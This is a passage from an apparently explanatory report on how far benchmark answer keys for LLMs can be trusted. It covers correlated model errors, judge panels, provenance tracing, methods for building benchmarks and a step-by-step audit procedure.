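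$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected from independent models}}{1 - \text{agreement expected from independent models}},$$

where the expected figure is for models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The observed figure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its first choice. A value of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would.

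Wrong answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. When a key is false, two good models both give the true answer and are marked as sharing an error. Suppose 5% of the keys on a four-option test are false and the models' real mistakes are random and independent. Two models that are right 50% of the time would then seem to share 35% of their errors, and two that are right 90% of the time would seem to share 78%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found cases of this in a test of 37 models on over 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, and in six of those the key was false or more than one option was correct. But such cases were rare and can't explain the errors shared by the Google and Writer models, which both missed about 22% of all questions.

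Models can also share errors because a wrong option is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide, and comparing each pair with that baseline. This is the right correction for finding pairs that are unusually alike. But if every model learned the same false claim from the same page, the baseline also rises, and the correction hides the dependence that concerns a benchmark builder.

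Studies from 2026 mostly report strong overlap:

- **Law.** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.
- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some overlap is unavoidable here, because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.
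- **Science questions.** *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample was only 46 questions, and at least one of its comparisons could have been due to chance.
- **Response drift.** *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is an exception. Across 62 tasks, Claude's and Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.12, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. It measured how far responses deviated on each task, though, and two models can deviate equally far in different ways.

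The figures from multiple-choice tests don't apply to short-answer benchmarks like SimpleQA. A question that asks for a year has dozens of plausible wrong answers, so models should give the same one by chance less often. A shared wrong answer is therefore better evidence of a common source.

### Using several models as a panel of checkers

Benchmark builders often ask several models to check a claim and accept the majority verdict. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent checkers that a panel is worth. If there are $k$ checkers and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

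$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten models that judged which of two responses was better. Their average correlation was 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This limit is about 4.9 in the first study and 2.6 in the second.

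In the second study, all nine judges were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, so a unanimous panel was wrong up to 15% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges marked a contradiction where the reference labels had none. A panel of fact-checkers with this tendency would reject true claims together.

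A panel can also do worse than its best member. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. If each of the 15 had been right 75% of the time, with independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But 15 models guessing at random among four options would reach about the same figure.

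Choosing models from different companies is sensible but doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors remained when the model family, prompt style or training seed changed. Kim and colleagues also used individual models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, and it overrated less accurate ones, especially those from its own developer, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

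Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on the multiple-choice version.

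A builder can measure $\rho$ by running the panel on a few hundred claims that people have confirmed in primary sources. Disagreement within a panel is still a good reason to send a claim to a person, but agreement is much weaker evidence. One checker with access to the harbour board's records would add more information than five extra models that all draw on the same web.

### Whether a repeated claim adds any evidence

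Philosophers have argued about a similar question, which is how much a second person's agreement is worth if that person relied on the first. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Let $X$ mean that the guru believes a claim $H$, and $Y$ that a follower does. By Bayes' rule, learning both facts multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

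A blind follower agrees with the guru whether $H$ is true or false, so the second fraction is 1 and the follower adds no evidence. A thousand more blind followers add none either. The same is true of someone who repeats the guru 80% of the time, regardless of whether the guru is right. A follower adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong, for example because he looks for objections that the guru missed.

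David Coady objected that even an uncritical follower can add evidence. In his example, which Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, people who trust a particular weather forecaster may know nothing about the weather but be good judges of forecasters, so their trust is a reason to believe the forecast.

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that complete dependence on another person doesn't make an opinion worthless, provided the believer relies on that person critically. A critical believer considers whether the source is reliable and whether the claim fits what she already knows. Lackey agrees that mere parroting adds nothing, but she doesn't consider someone who merely parrots a claim the equal of the person they repeat.

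Specifying what the second person would have done if the first had been wrong resolves much of this dispute. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* proposes asking how confidently an outsider could have predicted the agreement. In his example, Chad copies Beth's answers in a logic exam. If he is certain to copy whatever she wrote, his answer adds nothing. If he would notice and correct half of her mistakes, it adds something, as Lackey says. If he copies her only because he has found her reliable, the useful information is his opinion of Beth, and someone who already knows that opinion learns nothing more from seeing his answer. This also deals with Coady's case.

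Barnett also shows that people's judgments can be dependent even if the people have never been in contact. Suppose millions of people have separately discovered the same method of telling a chick's sex, which is right 90% of the time, and none of them ever misapplies it. Their unanimous verdict is no stronger evidence than one person's. Much the same is true of models that learned the same false date from the same page, even if their developers never exchanged anything.

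Suppose a model writes encyclopedia articles in which 90% of the dates are correct, and a human editor approves them. If the editor never changes a correct date, her approval multiplies the odds that a date is false by the share of false dates she misses.

| What happens to the model's date | False dates caught | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the date is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor reads only for style | 0% | 1 | 90% |
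| An editor checks quickly | 50% | 2 | 94.7% |
| An editor checks primary records | 95% | 20 | 99.4% |
| A second writer finds the same date independently | Does not apply | 90 | 99.9% |

The last row assumes that the second writer is also right 90% of the time and that errors take ten equally likely forms, as in the copying example. The style editor is a follower of the guru in Goldman's account. The other two editors add evidence on every account, but even the editor who uses primary records adds less than the independent writer.

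Coady's point applies if the editor chose this model because she had found it reliable. Her choice is then evidence that the model is reliable, but it counts only once, no matter how many articles she approves. It adds nothing for a benchmark builder who already knows how often the model is right.

The share of false dates that an editor catches depends on how she checks. She will miss the mistakes that both models make if she asks a second model, and a web search may turn up pages that repeat the claim. The annotators of FACTS Parametric, who saw Gemini's draft answer before they checked it, were in a similar position. A builder can estimate the share by planting known false dates in the drafts and counting how many the editor removes, as long as some of those false dates also appear in other models' answers and on websites.

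## Building a benchmark whose references have a known history

An editor can catch most of a model's false dates only if she checks them against something better than the web. Anyone building a new benchmark therefore has to decide early what kind of source will supply the answers. The options are primary records, old snapshots, recent pages that pass some screening, invented documents, and questions that a program generates from Wikipedia. Builders should probably combine them, because they fail in different ways.

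### Primary records

A primary record, such as a company register, weather reading, court judgment or manufacturer's catalogue, comes from someone who measured, decided or witnessed the thing it describes. There is little room for copying because the fact didn't pass through anyone else's text first. The record's age also matters less than it does for other sources. Last week's entry in a land register is about as trustworthy as one from 1990, although the web has changed a great deal since then.

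A record is good evidence only for what its maker was in a position to know. A court judgment shows what the court ordered, but the witness statements in the same file show only what the witnesses said. A company register gives the date a firm registered, which may be years after it opened its first shop. A watchmaker's records are good evidence of when it launched a watch, but poor evidence that the watch is the world's most popular.

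Primary records are also slow to use. Many exist only on paper or as scans, and a person should check the scanned image as well as the extracted text, because software can misread a scan. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from such an error. A model may also have written some newer records. If the minutes of a 2026 council meeting are a model's summary of a recording, the recording or the signed vote count is the better source.

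### Snapshots from before late 2022

A copy of Wikipedia from the autumn of 2022 is nearly free of machine-written text. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, but few people used it to write encyclopedia articles. The copy is also cheap and covers millions of subjects, and every team that uses it marks answers against the same text.

The copy gets older every year, so it suits questions whose answers can't change, such as a year of birth. It also contains every human mistake that nobody had noticed by the time it was made. A copy from 2012 calls the coati a Brazilian aardvark, and one from 2018 has the wrong release year for the Casio F-91W watch.

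Comparing the old copy with the current article catches some of these mistakes. For a fact that can't change, the two should agree. If they do, a model almost certainly didn't introduce the claim, though a person may still have got it wrong. If they differ, either an editor has corrected an error or someone has added one, and a person has to check which. Comparing the 2018 and 2022 copies would have flagged the Casio date, which editors had corrected in between. A program can compare the copies for a whole encyclopedia, so people need to look only at the differences.

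### Recent sources with screening

Questions about recent events need recent sources. A benchmark builder can run a detector on the candidate pages, exclude known machine-generated news sites, and prefer official websites, which contain much less machine-written text than commercial ones.

Screening candidate pages with a detector removes only part of the model output. Suppose 24% of the pages are machine-written, and the detector catches 72.5% of those and wrongly flags 4.5% of the rest. Removing every flagged page discards about 21% of the collection and lowers the machine-written share from 24% to about 8%. The machine-written pages that remain are the ones that most resemble human writing, and some human-written pages will repeat models' claims. Screening is a reasonable way to choose which pages are worth tracing, but someone still has to trace the claims.

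### Invented worlds

With RIKER, Roig avoids the question of whether a source is right by inventing all the facts. Most builders start with documents and pay people to extract answers from them. RIKER works in the opposite direction:

1. A program fills lists with invented names, addresses and amounts. It combines them into facts, for example that a certain agent let a certain property at a certain rent, and stores the facts in a database.
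2. Templates turn the facts into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The templates vary in tone and layout, and no language model takes part.
3. The program takes questions and answers from the database. Some need one document ("What is the monthly rent?") and others need many, such as a landlord's total rent for a given month.
4. About a tenth of the questions ask about people or details that appear nowhere in the documents. The only right answer is that the information isn't there.
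5. Fixed rules compare each response with the stored answer, so there is no judge model.

The answer key's error rate should be close to zero, though a bug could make a template leave out a clause that the database lists. If the documents leak into training data, the builder can run the program again with a different random seed. Roig tested this on four separately generated sets. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored between 82.9% and 84.4% on them, so the sets are close to interchangeable for strong models. Scores for the much weaker Granite-4-Small varied more, from 33.8% to 39.9%.

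Questions about people who don't exist are especially useful, because any specific answer must be false. In a larger test, DeepSeek-V3.1 found 95.1% of the facts in the documents, but it made up answers to 17.3% of the questions about facts that weren't in them.

RIKER tests reading comprehension, so finding the rent in an invented lease doesn't show that a model knows facts about the real world. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for good performance on real documents. The invented documents also never contradict one another, which makes them easier to work with than the web.

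A builder could change that by inventing a world and deciding which sources copy which. One newspaper could contain a false opening date for a lighthouse, four websites could repeat it, and a harbour register could have the right one. Because the builder would know the correct date, this would test whether a checking model counts independent sources or just pages. Roig suggests adding contradictions in future versions, but does not suggest adding copied claims.

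The paper on RIKER is an example of why recent sources need care. Its tables give the accuracy of the model GLM-4.6 as 81.4% on the middle-sized set of documents and 34.3% on the largest, but its discussion gives 70.9% and 26.6%. Roig discloses that AI drafted most of the wording and made the tables, and that people reviewed everything several times. The mismatch may simply be left over from an earlier round of results. Either way, a benchmark question about GLM-4.6's accuracy would have two answers in the paper, and the benchmark's builder would need the raw results to choose between them.

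### Questions that a program makes from Wikipedia

In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) automate nearly the whole job for questions about the real world:

1. A program collects Wikipedia sentences that have footnotes and splits each one at its footnotes. A language model rewrites every piece so that it makes sense alone.
2. The program downloads the cited pages, and a model checks whether at least one of them explicitly supports the piece. Pieces without support drop out.
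3. A model turns the rest into a small network of linked facts, for example connecting James Armstrong with the women's soccer team he coached. The program hides one name, which becomes the answer.
4. The program rewords other details, so that a date might become "9 months ago". For trick questions it replaces a detail at random, and the right response is that the question rests on a false premise.
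5. A model writes the question and checks that only one answer fits.

This produced 1,838 questions from 2,000 articles, half from 2024 and half from 2025. Students reviewed 200 of the questions, and 94.5% passed. Ten of the eleven failures were badly worded questions, so the pass rate mainly reflects wording. The students were told to check whether the text taken from Wikipedia justified each answer, so an answer based on a false statement in Wikipedia would pass. The review therefore doesn't estimate how often the answer key is wrong.

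Do and colleagues rely on the footnotes as "human-verified evidence". That description was fair for most articles in 2021, but it is less safe for those from 2024 and 2025, when detectors were flagging a noticeable share of new articles as model-generated.

The support check in the second step removes the most common fault that Wiki Education found in machine-written articles, where the cited source is real but doesn't contain the claim. Do and colleagues also found a fair number of unsupported claims, which they attributed mostly to dead links and incomplete downloads. In articles that a model wrote, the sources may never have contained some of these claims, but dropping the claims is right either way.

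The check can't show whether the cited page is correct. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) states this limit in its instructions to annotators, who judge whether a set of sentences S supports a claim "supposing the contents of S were true". IRB depends on the same assumption. A question still gets into the benchmark if the cited page is from a machine-generated news site, or from a newspaper that took the fact from the article.

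IRB could catch some of these cases by looking up when each sentence entered the article and setting aside every question whose source is newer than the sentence. This would take little extra work, because IRB already estimates when each cited page came out so that it can sort questions by how recent their evidence is.

### Fresh questions against clean references

Builders like recent material because it reduces test leakage: models haven't had time to learn it. In Do and colleagues' results, GPT-5 answered 48.4% of the questions from 2024 without any sources, but only 30.4% of those from 2025. With pages from a search program, it scored 81.4% and 83.5%. The newer questions were harder to answer from memory but no harder to look up. But the share of machine-written text on the web also grew between 2024 and 2025, so choosing newer material increases the risk of reference contamination.

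Using recent questions doesn't fully prevent leakage either. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. They call a claim contaminated if a model has already learned the evidence needed to check it, which is a form of test leakage and a separate problem from machine-written references. To find such claims, they had six models write a fact-check of each one from memory, then compared the evidence each model gave with the evidence in the professional article, using one measure of shared wording and two of similar meaning. The share of claims that exceeded the threshold on all three measures ranged from 17% for GPT-5.2 to 29% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

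New claims are often about old facts. One claim from November 2025 was about a law that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986, and another from December 2025 was about an English town that cancelled its fireworks in 2022 for the sake of a visiting walrus. A model could use Barron Trump's birth year, 2006, and the minimum age for senators, 30, to reject the claim that he had announced a Senate run for 2028.

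All six models scored higher on the claims they seemed to know, by up to 11 points on a measure that weights each type of verdict equally. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the highest score on those claims, but GPT-5.2 had the highest on the others.

These figures are rough. The method flagged 23% of claims from GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end in October 2023, and a smaller share from GPT-5.2, whose data run to August 2025. So it may partly pick up evidence that a model can guess. On a sample that people labelled by hand, the two measures of meaning agreed with the labels only 76% and 82% of the time. Some of the 11 points may also come from familiar claims being easier to check with a search engine, rather than from leakage, although He and colleagues found the two groups similar in topic and style.

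Only 154 of the 901 claims were unfamiliar to all six models by every measure, so a benchmark builder who wants claims that no model knows would have to discard about five-sixths of a collection that was already new. The remaining claims are also likely to be the hardest to settle from older sources, so their answers depend most on the recent web.

The conflict is much milder if the builder treats the age of a question separately from the age of its source. A test of what a model remembers has to use facts old enough for the model to have learned them. The builder can write new questions about such facts, answer them from old records or snapshots, and keep the questions private.

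To test a model that can search, the builder needs facts the model hasn't learned. These can come from new primary records, such as an electoral commission's count or last Tuesday's rainfall at a particular station. Old records that have only just been digitised are better still, because no model could have written them. If an archive put the Port Ellery harbour board's 1887 report online last month, for example, its contents would be new to every current model.

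### What the tools for recording history can prove

Wikipedia stores every version of an article, so you can find when a sentence was added and which account added it. The history doesn't record where the editor got the claim or whether a model wrote the sentence. WikiBlame, a free tool, finds the version that introduced a phrase. Its quick mode uses binary search, so it needs only about ten steps for 1,000 versions.

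The quick mode can go wrong if a phrase disappeared and later returned. "Fluffle", the supposed word for a group of rabbits, appeared in Wikipedia in 2007, disappeared in 2010 and returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. If the search starts with a version from 2012, it doesn't find the word, moves to later versions and stops at 2015. The source then seems older than the sentence, and the circular reporting goes unnoticed. Searching every version takes longer but avoids this error.

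The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves dated copies of web pages. A copy from May 2021 shows that the page had that text by then. This is much better evidence than the date printed on the page, which the owner can set to anything. The lack of a copy is not evidence of the page's age, because the archive visits many pages rarely or never. A benchmark builder should ask the archive to save every page on the day an annotator uses it, and should keep a private copy in case the archived one goes offline.

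**PROV.** In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common format for describing how something came about. It has three basic parts:

- An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as one version of an article.
- An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as writing or translating.
- An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

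In the lighthouse example, the newspaper article is an entity, the reporter is an agent, and her writing is an activity that used another entity, the encyclopedia article. PROV can also record that one entity quotes another, revises it, or has it as a primary source. If a builder stores every chain this way, a program can list all the answers that depend on a retracted paper within seconds. But someone has to enter the links, and PROV records a false link the same way as a true one.

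In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, in which its makers answer standard questions about why they made it, how they collected the data, what errors they know of and who maintains it. A datasheet describes the whole dataset, so it won't give the history of each individual answer. It is the right place for the makers to state their rules, such as whether annotators could use chatbots or read the AI summaries above their search results. Readers have to trust the makers that the annotators followed those rules.

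The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record to a file. A camera or program lists what it did, such as taking a photograph or generating an image with a model. It then computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the list and the code with a secret key. Anyone can later check whose key signed them and whether the file has changed since.

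A valid signature shows where a file came from, not that its content is true. The Port Ellery tourist board could sign a genuine, unaltered photograph of its own leaflet, and the leaflet would still give 1878. Missing credentials prove nothing, because many websites strip them from uploads and most text on the web never had any. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists provenance among the things to check in machine-generated data, but its overview of measures includes a provenance measure only for images and video, not for text. For a benchmark, signatures are most useful on scans. If an archive signs its scan of the harbour board's report, a builder can show years later that nobody has altered the file.

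### A record for each item

*DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long research tasks, comes close to what a builder needs. For each answer, it stores how the researchers derived the value, every source with a grade and the reason for it, and one of three labels. "Single" means that only one independent public source exists, "consistent" that independent sources agree, and "divergent" that public sources conflict. For divergent cases, it stores either a range or a value with an explanation of why that value was chosen. A builder concerned about reference contamination should also record the chain of copying, any model involvement and an expiry date.

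The number of independent roots is the hardest field to fill. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a model to group sources by where their evidence originated and to pass an answer only if there are at least two origins. Two reporters who each gathered their own information about the same event count as two origins. A model can make a useful first pass, but it has to guess when a page doesn't name its source.

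The release year of the Casio F-91W shows how a record might look. Casio's own product page, *F-91W watches*, mentions the watch's "1989 launch".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | In what year did Casio release the F-91W? |
| Claim | Casio released it in 1989. |
| First source | Casio, the manufacturer, on its product page |
| Date of the source | None on the page. Enter the day on which the annotator saves a copy. |
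| Chain for 1989 | Casio → probably the television station KSNV's report of June 2019 → Wikipedia, since 2019 |
| Chain for 1991 | Unsourced Wikipedia edit, March 2009 → probably a BBC article, April 2011 → support for keeping 1991 in Wikipedia |
| Independent roots | One for 1989 (Casio) and one for 1991 (the unsourced edit) |
| Label | Divergent. The answer is 1989, because 1991 has no known source before the edit. |
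| Model involvement | None in the wrong date, which is from 2009. Unknown for the wording of Casio's page. |
| Checker | Names of two people who opened the sources, the second without seeing the first one's answer |
| Expiry date | December 2028, or sooner if Casio changes its page or a catalogue from the period turns up |

The answer is almost certainly right, but the record shows a weakness in its sourcing. All the evidence for 1989 seems to go back to Casio, and the product page does not date from 1989, so whoever wrote it could have looked up the year online.

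Primary sources still gave 1989 while Wikipedia wrongly gave 1991, so they can't have taken the year from Wikipedia. For the same reason, an archived Casio page from between 2009 and 2019 that gives 1989 would be better evidence than today's page. A catalogue or advertisement dated 1989 would be better still. A builder who accepts a single root only if it is a record made at the time should hold this question back until such a record is found.

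The page also supports only the year. Other sources give June 1989, but a question asking for the month would need a source that supports it. Cheng and colleagues note that the wording of questions in FACTS Parametric generally states or strongly implies how precise the answer has to be.

### What an item costs

Few benchmark builders publish their costs. Do and colleagues spent about $18 and 16 hours of running time generating their 1,838 questions with GPT-4.1-mini, or roughly one cent per question, excluding the researchers' own work and the students' review. RIKER has no annotation costs, so more questions are almost free once someone has written the program.

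Tracing a claim by hand costs far more, and there seems to be no published price for it. If one person takes 45 minutes to trace an answer, a second takes 20 minutes to check it, and both cost $40 an hour, each item costs about $43. At that rate, 300 items would cost $13,000, and 1,838 about $80,000. These times are guesses, and obscure subjects could easily take longer.

A small set with traced answers can still be a better choice than a large set with automatic ones. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error from sampling is about ±4.5 points with 300 questions and ±1.8 points with 1,838. But if 3% of the automatic answers are false, they could account for a lead of almost six points, however many questions there are.

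The two methods also work well together. A pipeline like IRB can supply thousands of candidates for tens of dollars, and a program can discard those that fail the date check, so people work only on the rest.

The builder can also save money by taking many answers from one good register, because they have to investigate how it works only once. But if 200 answers come from a single register of lighthouses, they also share its mistakes. If a column turned out to hold construction dates instead of opening dates, a large part of the answer key would be wrong. The builder should compare a few dozen entries with other records before using the rest.

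## Auditing a benchmark that already exists

Most people who rely on a benchmark didn't build it, so they have to decide how far to trust the questions, answer key and scores they are given.

A score can be a warning sign if it is higher than the share of labels that are correct. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet models score as high as 98.8%. A model with that score disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels, so it must reproduce at least 89% of the wrong ones (9.3 of 10.5 percentage points). It has learned to sort documents as the original labellers did, including their mistakes. An auditor can do the same subtraction for any benchmark after estimating the error rate of its answer key.

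### Step 1: Check a random sample without seeing the key

To estimate how many of a benchmark's stored answers (its keys) are false, an auditor can draw 300 items at random and have people answer the questions from primary sources, without seeing the keys or links. The auditor then compares their answers with the keys. If 9 of the 300 keys are false, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%. If none are false, the upper limit is still about 1%, because a random sample of 300 from a benchmark with 1% false keys would contain no false keys about one time in twenty. A sample of 1,000 would narrow the interval around 3% to roughly 2% to 4%.

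Hiding the answers matters because a plausible answer is easy to accept. When Seo and colleagues audited fact-checking benchmarks, people read a model's reasoning and decided whether it was correct. This is faster than checking from scratch, but a fluent argument can persuade a tired reader.

The auditor should decide in advance how many people must reject an answer before it counts as false. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers to the biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer and that the others had missed. *DeepFact* (2026) warns that experts also overlook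 evidence when they check long research reports, and that few people are qualified to correct them. Two checkers, with a third to settle disputes, are a reasonable minimum.

Models cost less than human auditors but are less reliable. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, model judges missed about a third of the wrong image labels that a human annotator found, and on one dataset they missed almost all of them. Models' disagreement with an answer key also doesn't prove the key wrong. *From Small to Large* describes 94 medical questions on which none of twelve models matched the key and at least eight agreed on a different answer. The auditors, which were also models, upheld the objection to the key for only 59 of these questions.

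Statistical methods can find suspect questions quickly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used patterns in models' scores to flag questions in nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged questions had evident flaws. Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to find suspect questions. GPT-5.4, given several models' opinions, judged that about 95% of their 200 most suspect questions had wrong labels.

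But these methods can't replace a random sample. Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the one in the answer key. If an item's key contained a false claim that all the models had learned, the item would be among those left out.

### Step 2: Sort the false keys by cause

For each false key, the auditor traces the answer back as far as possible and records what went wrong. Some of the examples below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that Gema, Leang and colleagues re-checked by hand in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024).

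| Cause | What the auditor finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human slip | The source is right and the key is wrong | MMLU virology keys that probably went wrong when someone extracted them from a textbook |
| Outdated fact | The answer was right when the annotator wrote it | An accounting rule that has since changed |
| Ambiguous question | Good sources support different answers | How corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013 |
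| Older citogenesis | The sources lead back to an unsourced claim from before late 2022 | The Casio F-91W's release in "1991" |
| Machine-written source | The trail ends at a later page that a model probably wrote, and no older source has the claim | A date from a machine-generated news site |
| Unknown | The trail ends at a page with no author, date or older copy | A tourist board's undated page |

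Any error in the answer key can distort scores, but only errors from machine-written sources show that the benchmark rewards agreement with earlier models. If a model drafted the key, its mistakes count too. The auditor shouldn't check the answers by rerunning the process that produced them, because the rerun can repeat the same errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which models apply written rules, found that the program generating the reference answers and the replay meant to verify them shared errors.

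The "unknown" category will often be large, and the auditor should report it instead of guessing. Suppose two of the nine false keys came from machine-written pages and three are unknown. Contamination then caused false keys in 0.7% to 1.7% of the sampled items. Allowing for sampling error, the range for the whole benchmark is about 0.2% to 3.8%.

Some errors in a benchmark come from an older one. Land and Bikel found that errors in older datasets, such as the school mathematics set GSM8K, reappear unchanged in benchmarks that reuse their questions. An auditor who finds an inherited error should tell the maintainers of both benchmarks.

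### Step 3: Compare older sources with newer ones

If machine-written text is causing the false keys, they should be more common among items whose sources date from after late 2022. The auditor can split the sample by source date, using archived copies to date the pages where possible, and compare error rates. But nine false keys are far too few for this comparison, because a split of three and six could easily be due to chance.

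Comparing models' scores on the two groups uses every item, not just the audited ones, but a raw gap proves little. Newer questions may cover different subjects or be harder, and models may have seen less about recent events in training. For example, Wang and colleagues recorded the source document and paragraph for every question in IndustrialKnowEval, so an auditor could easily split the benchmark by date. But most of its research papers are from about 2023 to 2025, while its textbooks and standards are older, so a gap between old and new questions would partly reflect the type of source.

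It is better to match questions by subject, type and difficulty, and then look at whether one family of models gains on the others. The scores here are invented:

| | Older sources | Newer sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models from the suspected family | 60% | 58% |
| Other models | 55% | 50% |
| Lead | 5 points | 8 points |

Both groups do worse on newer sources, but that could just mean the questions are harder. The suspected family's lead also grows by three points, which is more interesting. This could still have an innocent explanation, such as more recent training data, so the models should have similar training cutoffs.

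It also takes many questions. Suppose two models are compared, and on 30% of questions one is marked right and the other wrong. With 500 older and 500 newer questions, the margin of error on the change in one model's lead between the two sets is about seven points, so a three-point change could easily be chance. With 5,000 of each, the margin would be about two points.

### Step 4: See which models repeat the false answers

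For each false key, the auditor records which models gave the false answer and which gave the true one. If one company's model was probably the source of the false text, the auditor also checks whether that company's models repeat the false answer more often than other companies' models do.

A sample of 300 rarely contains enough false keys to answer this. Suppose it contains nine, and models in general repeat a false key 20% of the time. A model would have to repeat at least five of the nine before chance became an unlikely explanation. A model that repeats half of all false keys would reach five only half the time, and one that repeats 30% would do so only 10% of the time. The test may have even fewer keys to work with, because only two of the nine may have come from machine-written pages. Testing several models from the same family helps less than testing unrelated models, because models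 in a family probably share the error for the same reason.

The auditor therefore needs more false keys. If 3% of SimpleQA's 4,326 keys are false, there are about 130 to find. The best way to find them is to search by provenance, for example for items whose source is newer than the sentence it supports or whose link leads to a known machine-generated site. Searching for items where models disagree with the key would miss the errors that the models share with it.

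A cluster of matches can also come from test leakage. Gema and colleagues found that on professional law and formal logic, models matched the keys of faulty MMLU questions at least as often as those of sound ones. They suggest that the models may have memorised the test. Machine-written sources can hardly be the reason, since MMLU is older than ChatGPT. (Some of the faulty questions were merely unclear, so a model could also have matched the key by understanding what the writer meant.)

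Sorting the false keys into human slips and machine-written errors, as in step 2, helps to separate leakage from contamination. A model that memorised leaked keys would repeat both kinds of error. If a model repeats half of the machine-written errors but almost none of the human slips, leakage is an unlikely explanation. This comparison needs dozens of false keys of each kind.

### Step 5: Publish corrected scores and withdraw bad items

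An auditor who has checked only a sample can still estimate a correction to a model's score. Suppose a model scored 88% on the whole benchmark and, on the nine false keys in a sample of 300 questions, gave the key's false answer four times and the true answer twice. It gained a net two undeserved points in the sample, so its corrected score is about 87.3%. If nobody recorded how the model answered those nine questions, the auditor can only publish a range. With a key error rate of up to 5.6%, that range is 82.4% to 93.6%.

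When a primary source settles the answer, the auditor should correct the key and regrade the stored responses. If good sources conflict, the auditor should remove the item. If an item's only source is discredited, the auditor should withdraw the item until someone finds another source, even if the answer might be true. Each change needs a new version number so that nobody compares scores from the old key with scores from the new one.

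Dropping many questions changes what the benchmark measures. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses *BenchMarker* (2026), which removed badly written questions from several benchmarks. This changed the rankings more than removing questions at random did. The result suggests that bad writing matters, but the remaining questions may also differ in subject and difficulty. Repairing the questions and retesting every model would give a fairer comparison.

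People, rather than models, should repair flawed questions. When models rewrote questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA, the share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but a checking program found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions.

### Step 6: For live search, save the pages and mark again

A checker that searches the web has no answer key to sample, so the auditor first has to save every page the checker retrieves, with the date and the search query. People then check a random sample of the checker's verdicts against primary sources, as in step 1.

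Next, the auditor removes pages from machine-written sites and has the checker mark the same responses again. The auditor can identify these sites using journalists' lists, a detector or both. Removing any pages will usually reduce the number of supported claims, so the auditor also needs a comparison that removes the same number of randomly chosen pages instead. Suppose 82% of claims have support at first, 76% without the machine-written sites, and 80% without the random pages. Then about four points of the six-point drop depend on the machine-written sites in particular.

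Some of those claims may still be true, so people have to check a sample before concluding that the original score was too high. Marking the unchanged pages twice is also worthwhile, because a checking model may give different verdicts on the same evidence.

Another test is to exclude every page that first appeared after the tested model wrote its response. This removes any page made from that response, even if the page doesn't look machine-written.

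### What published audits have found

No published audit covers all of these steps, but several have checked large numbers of items.

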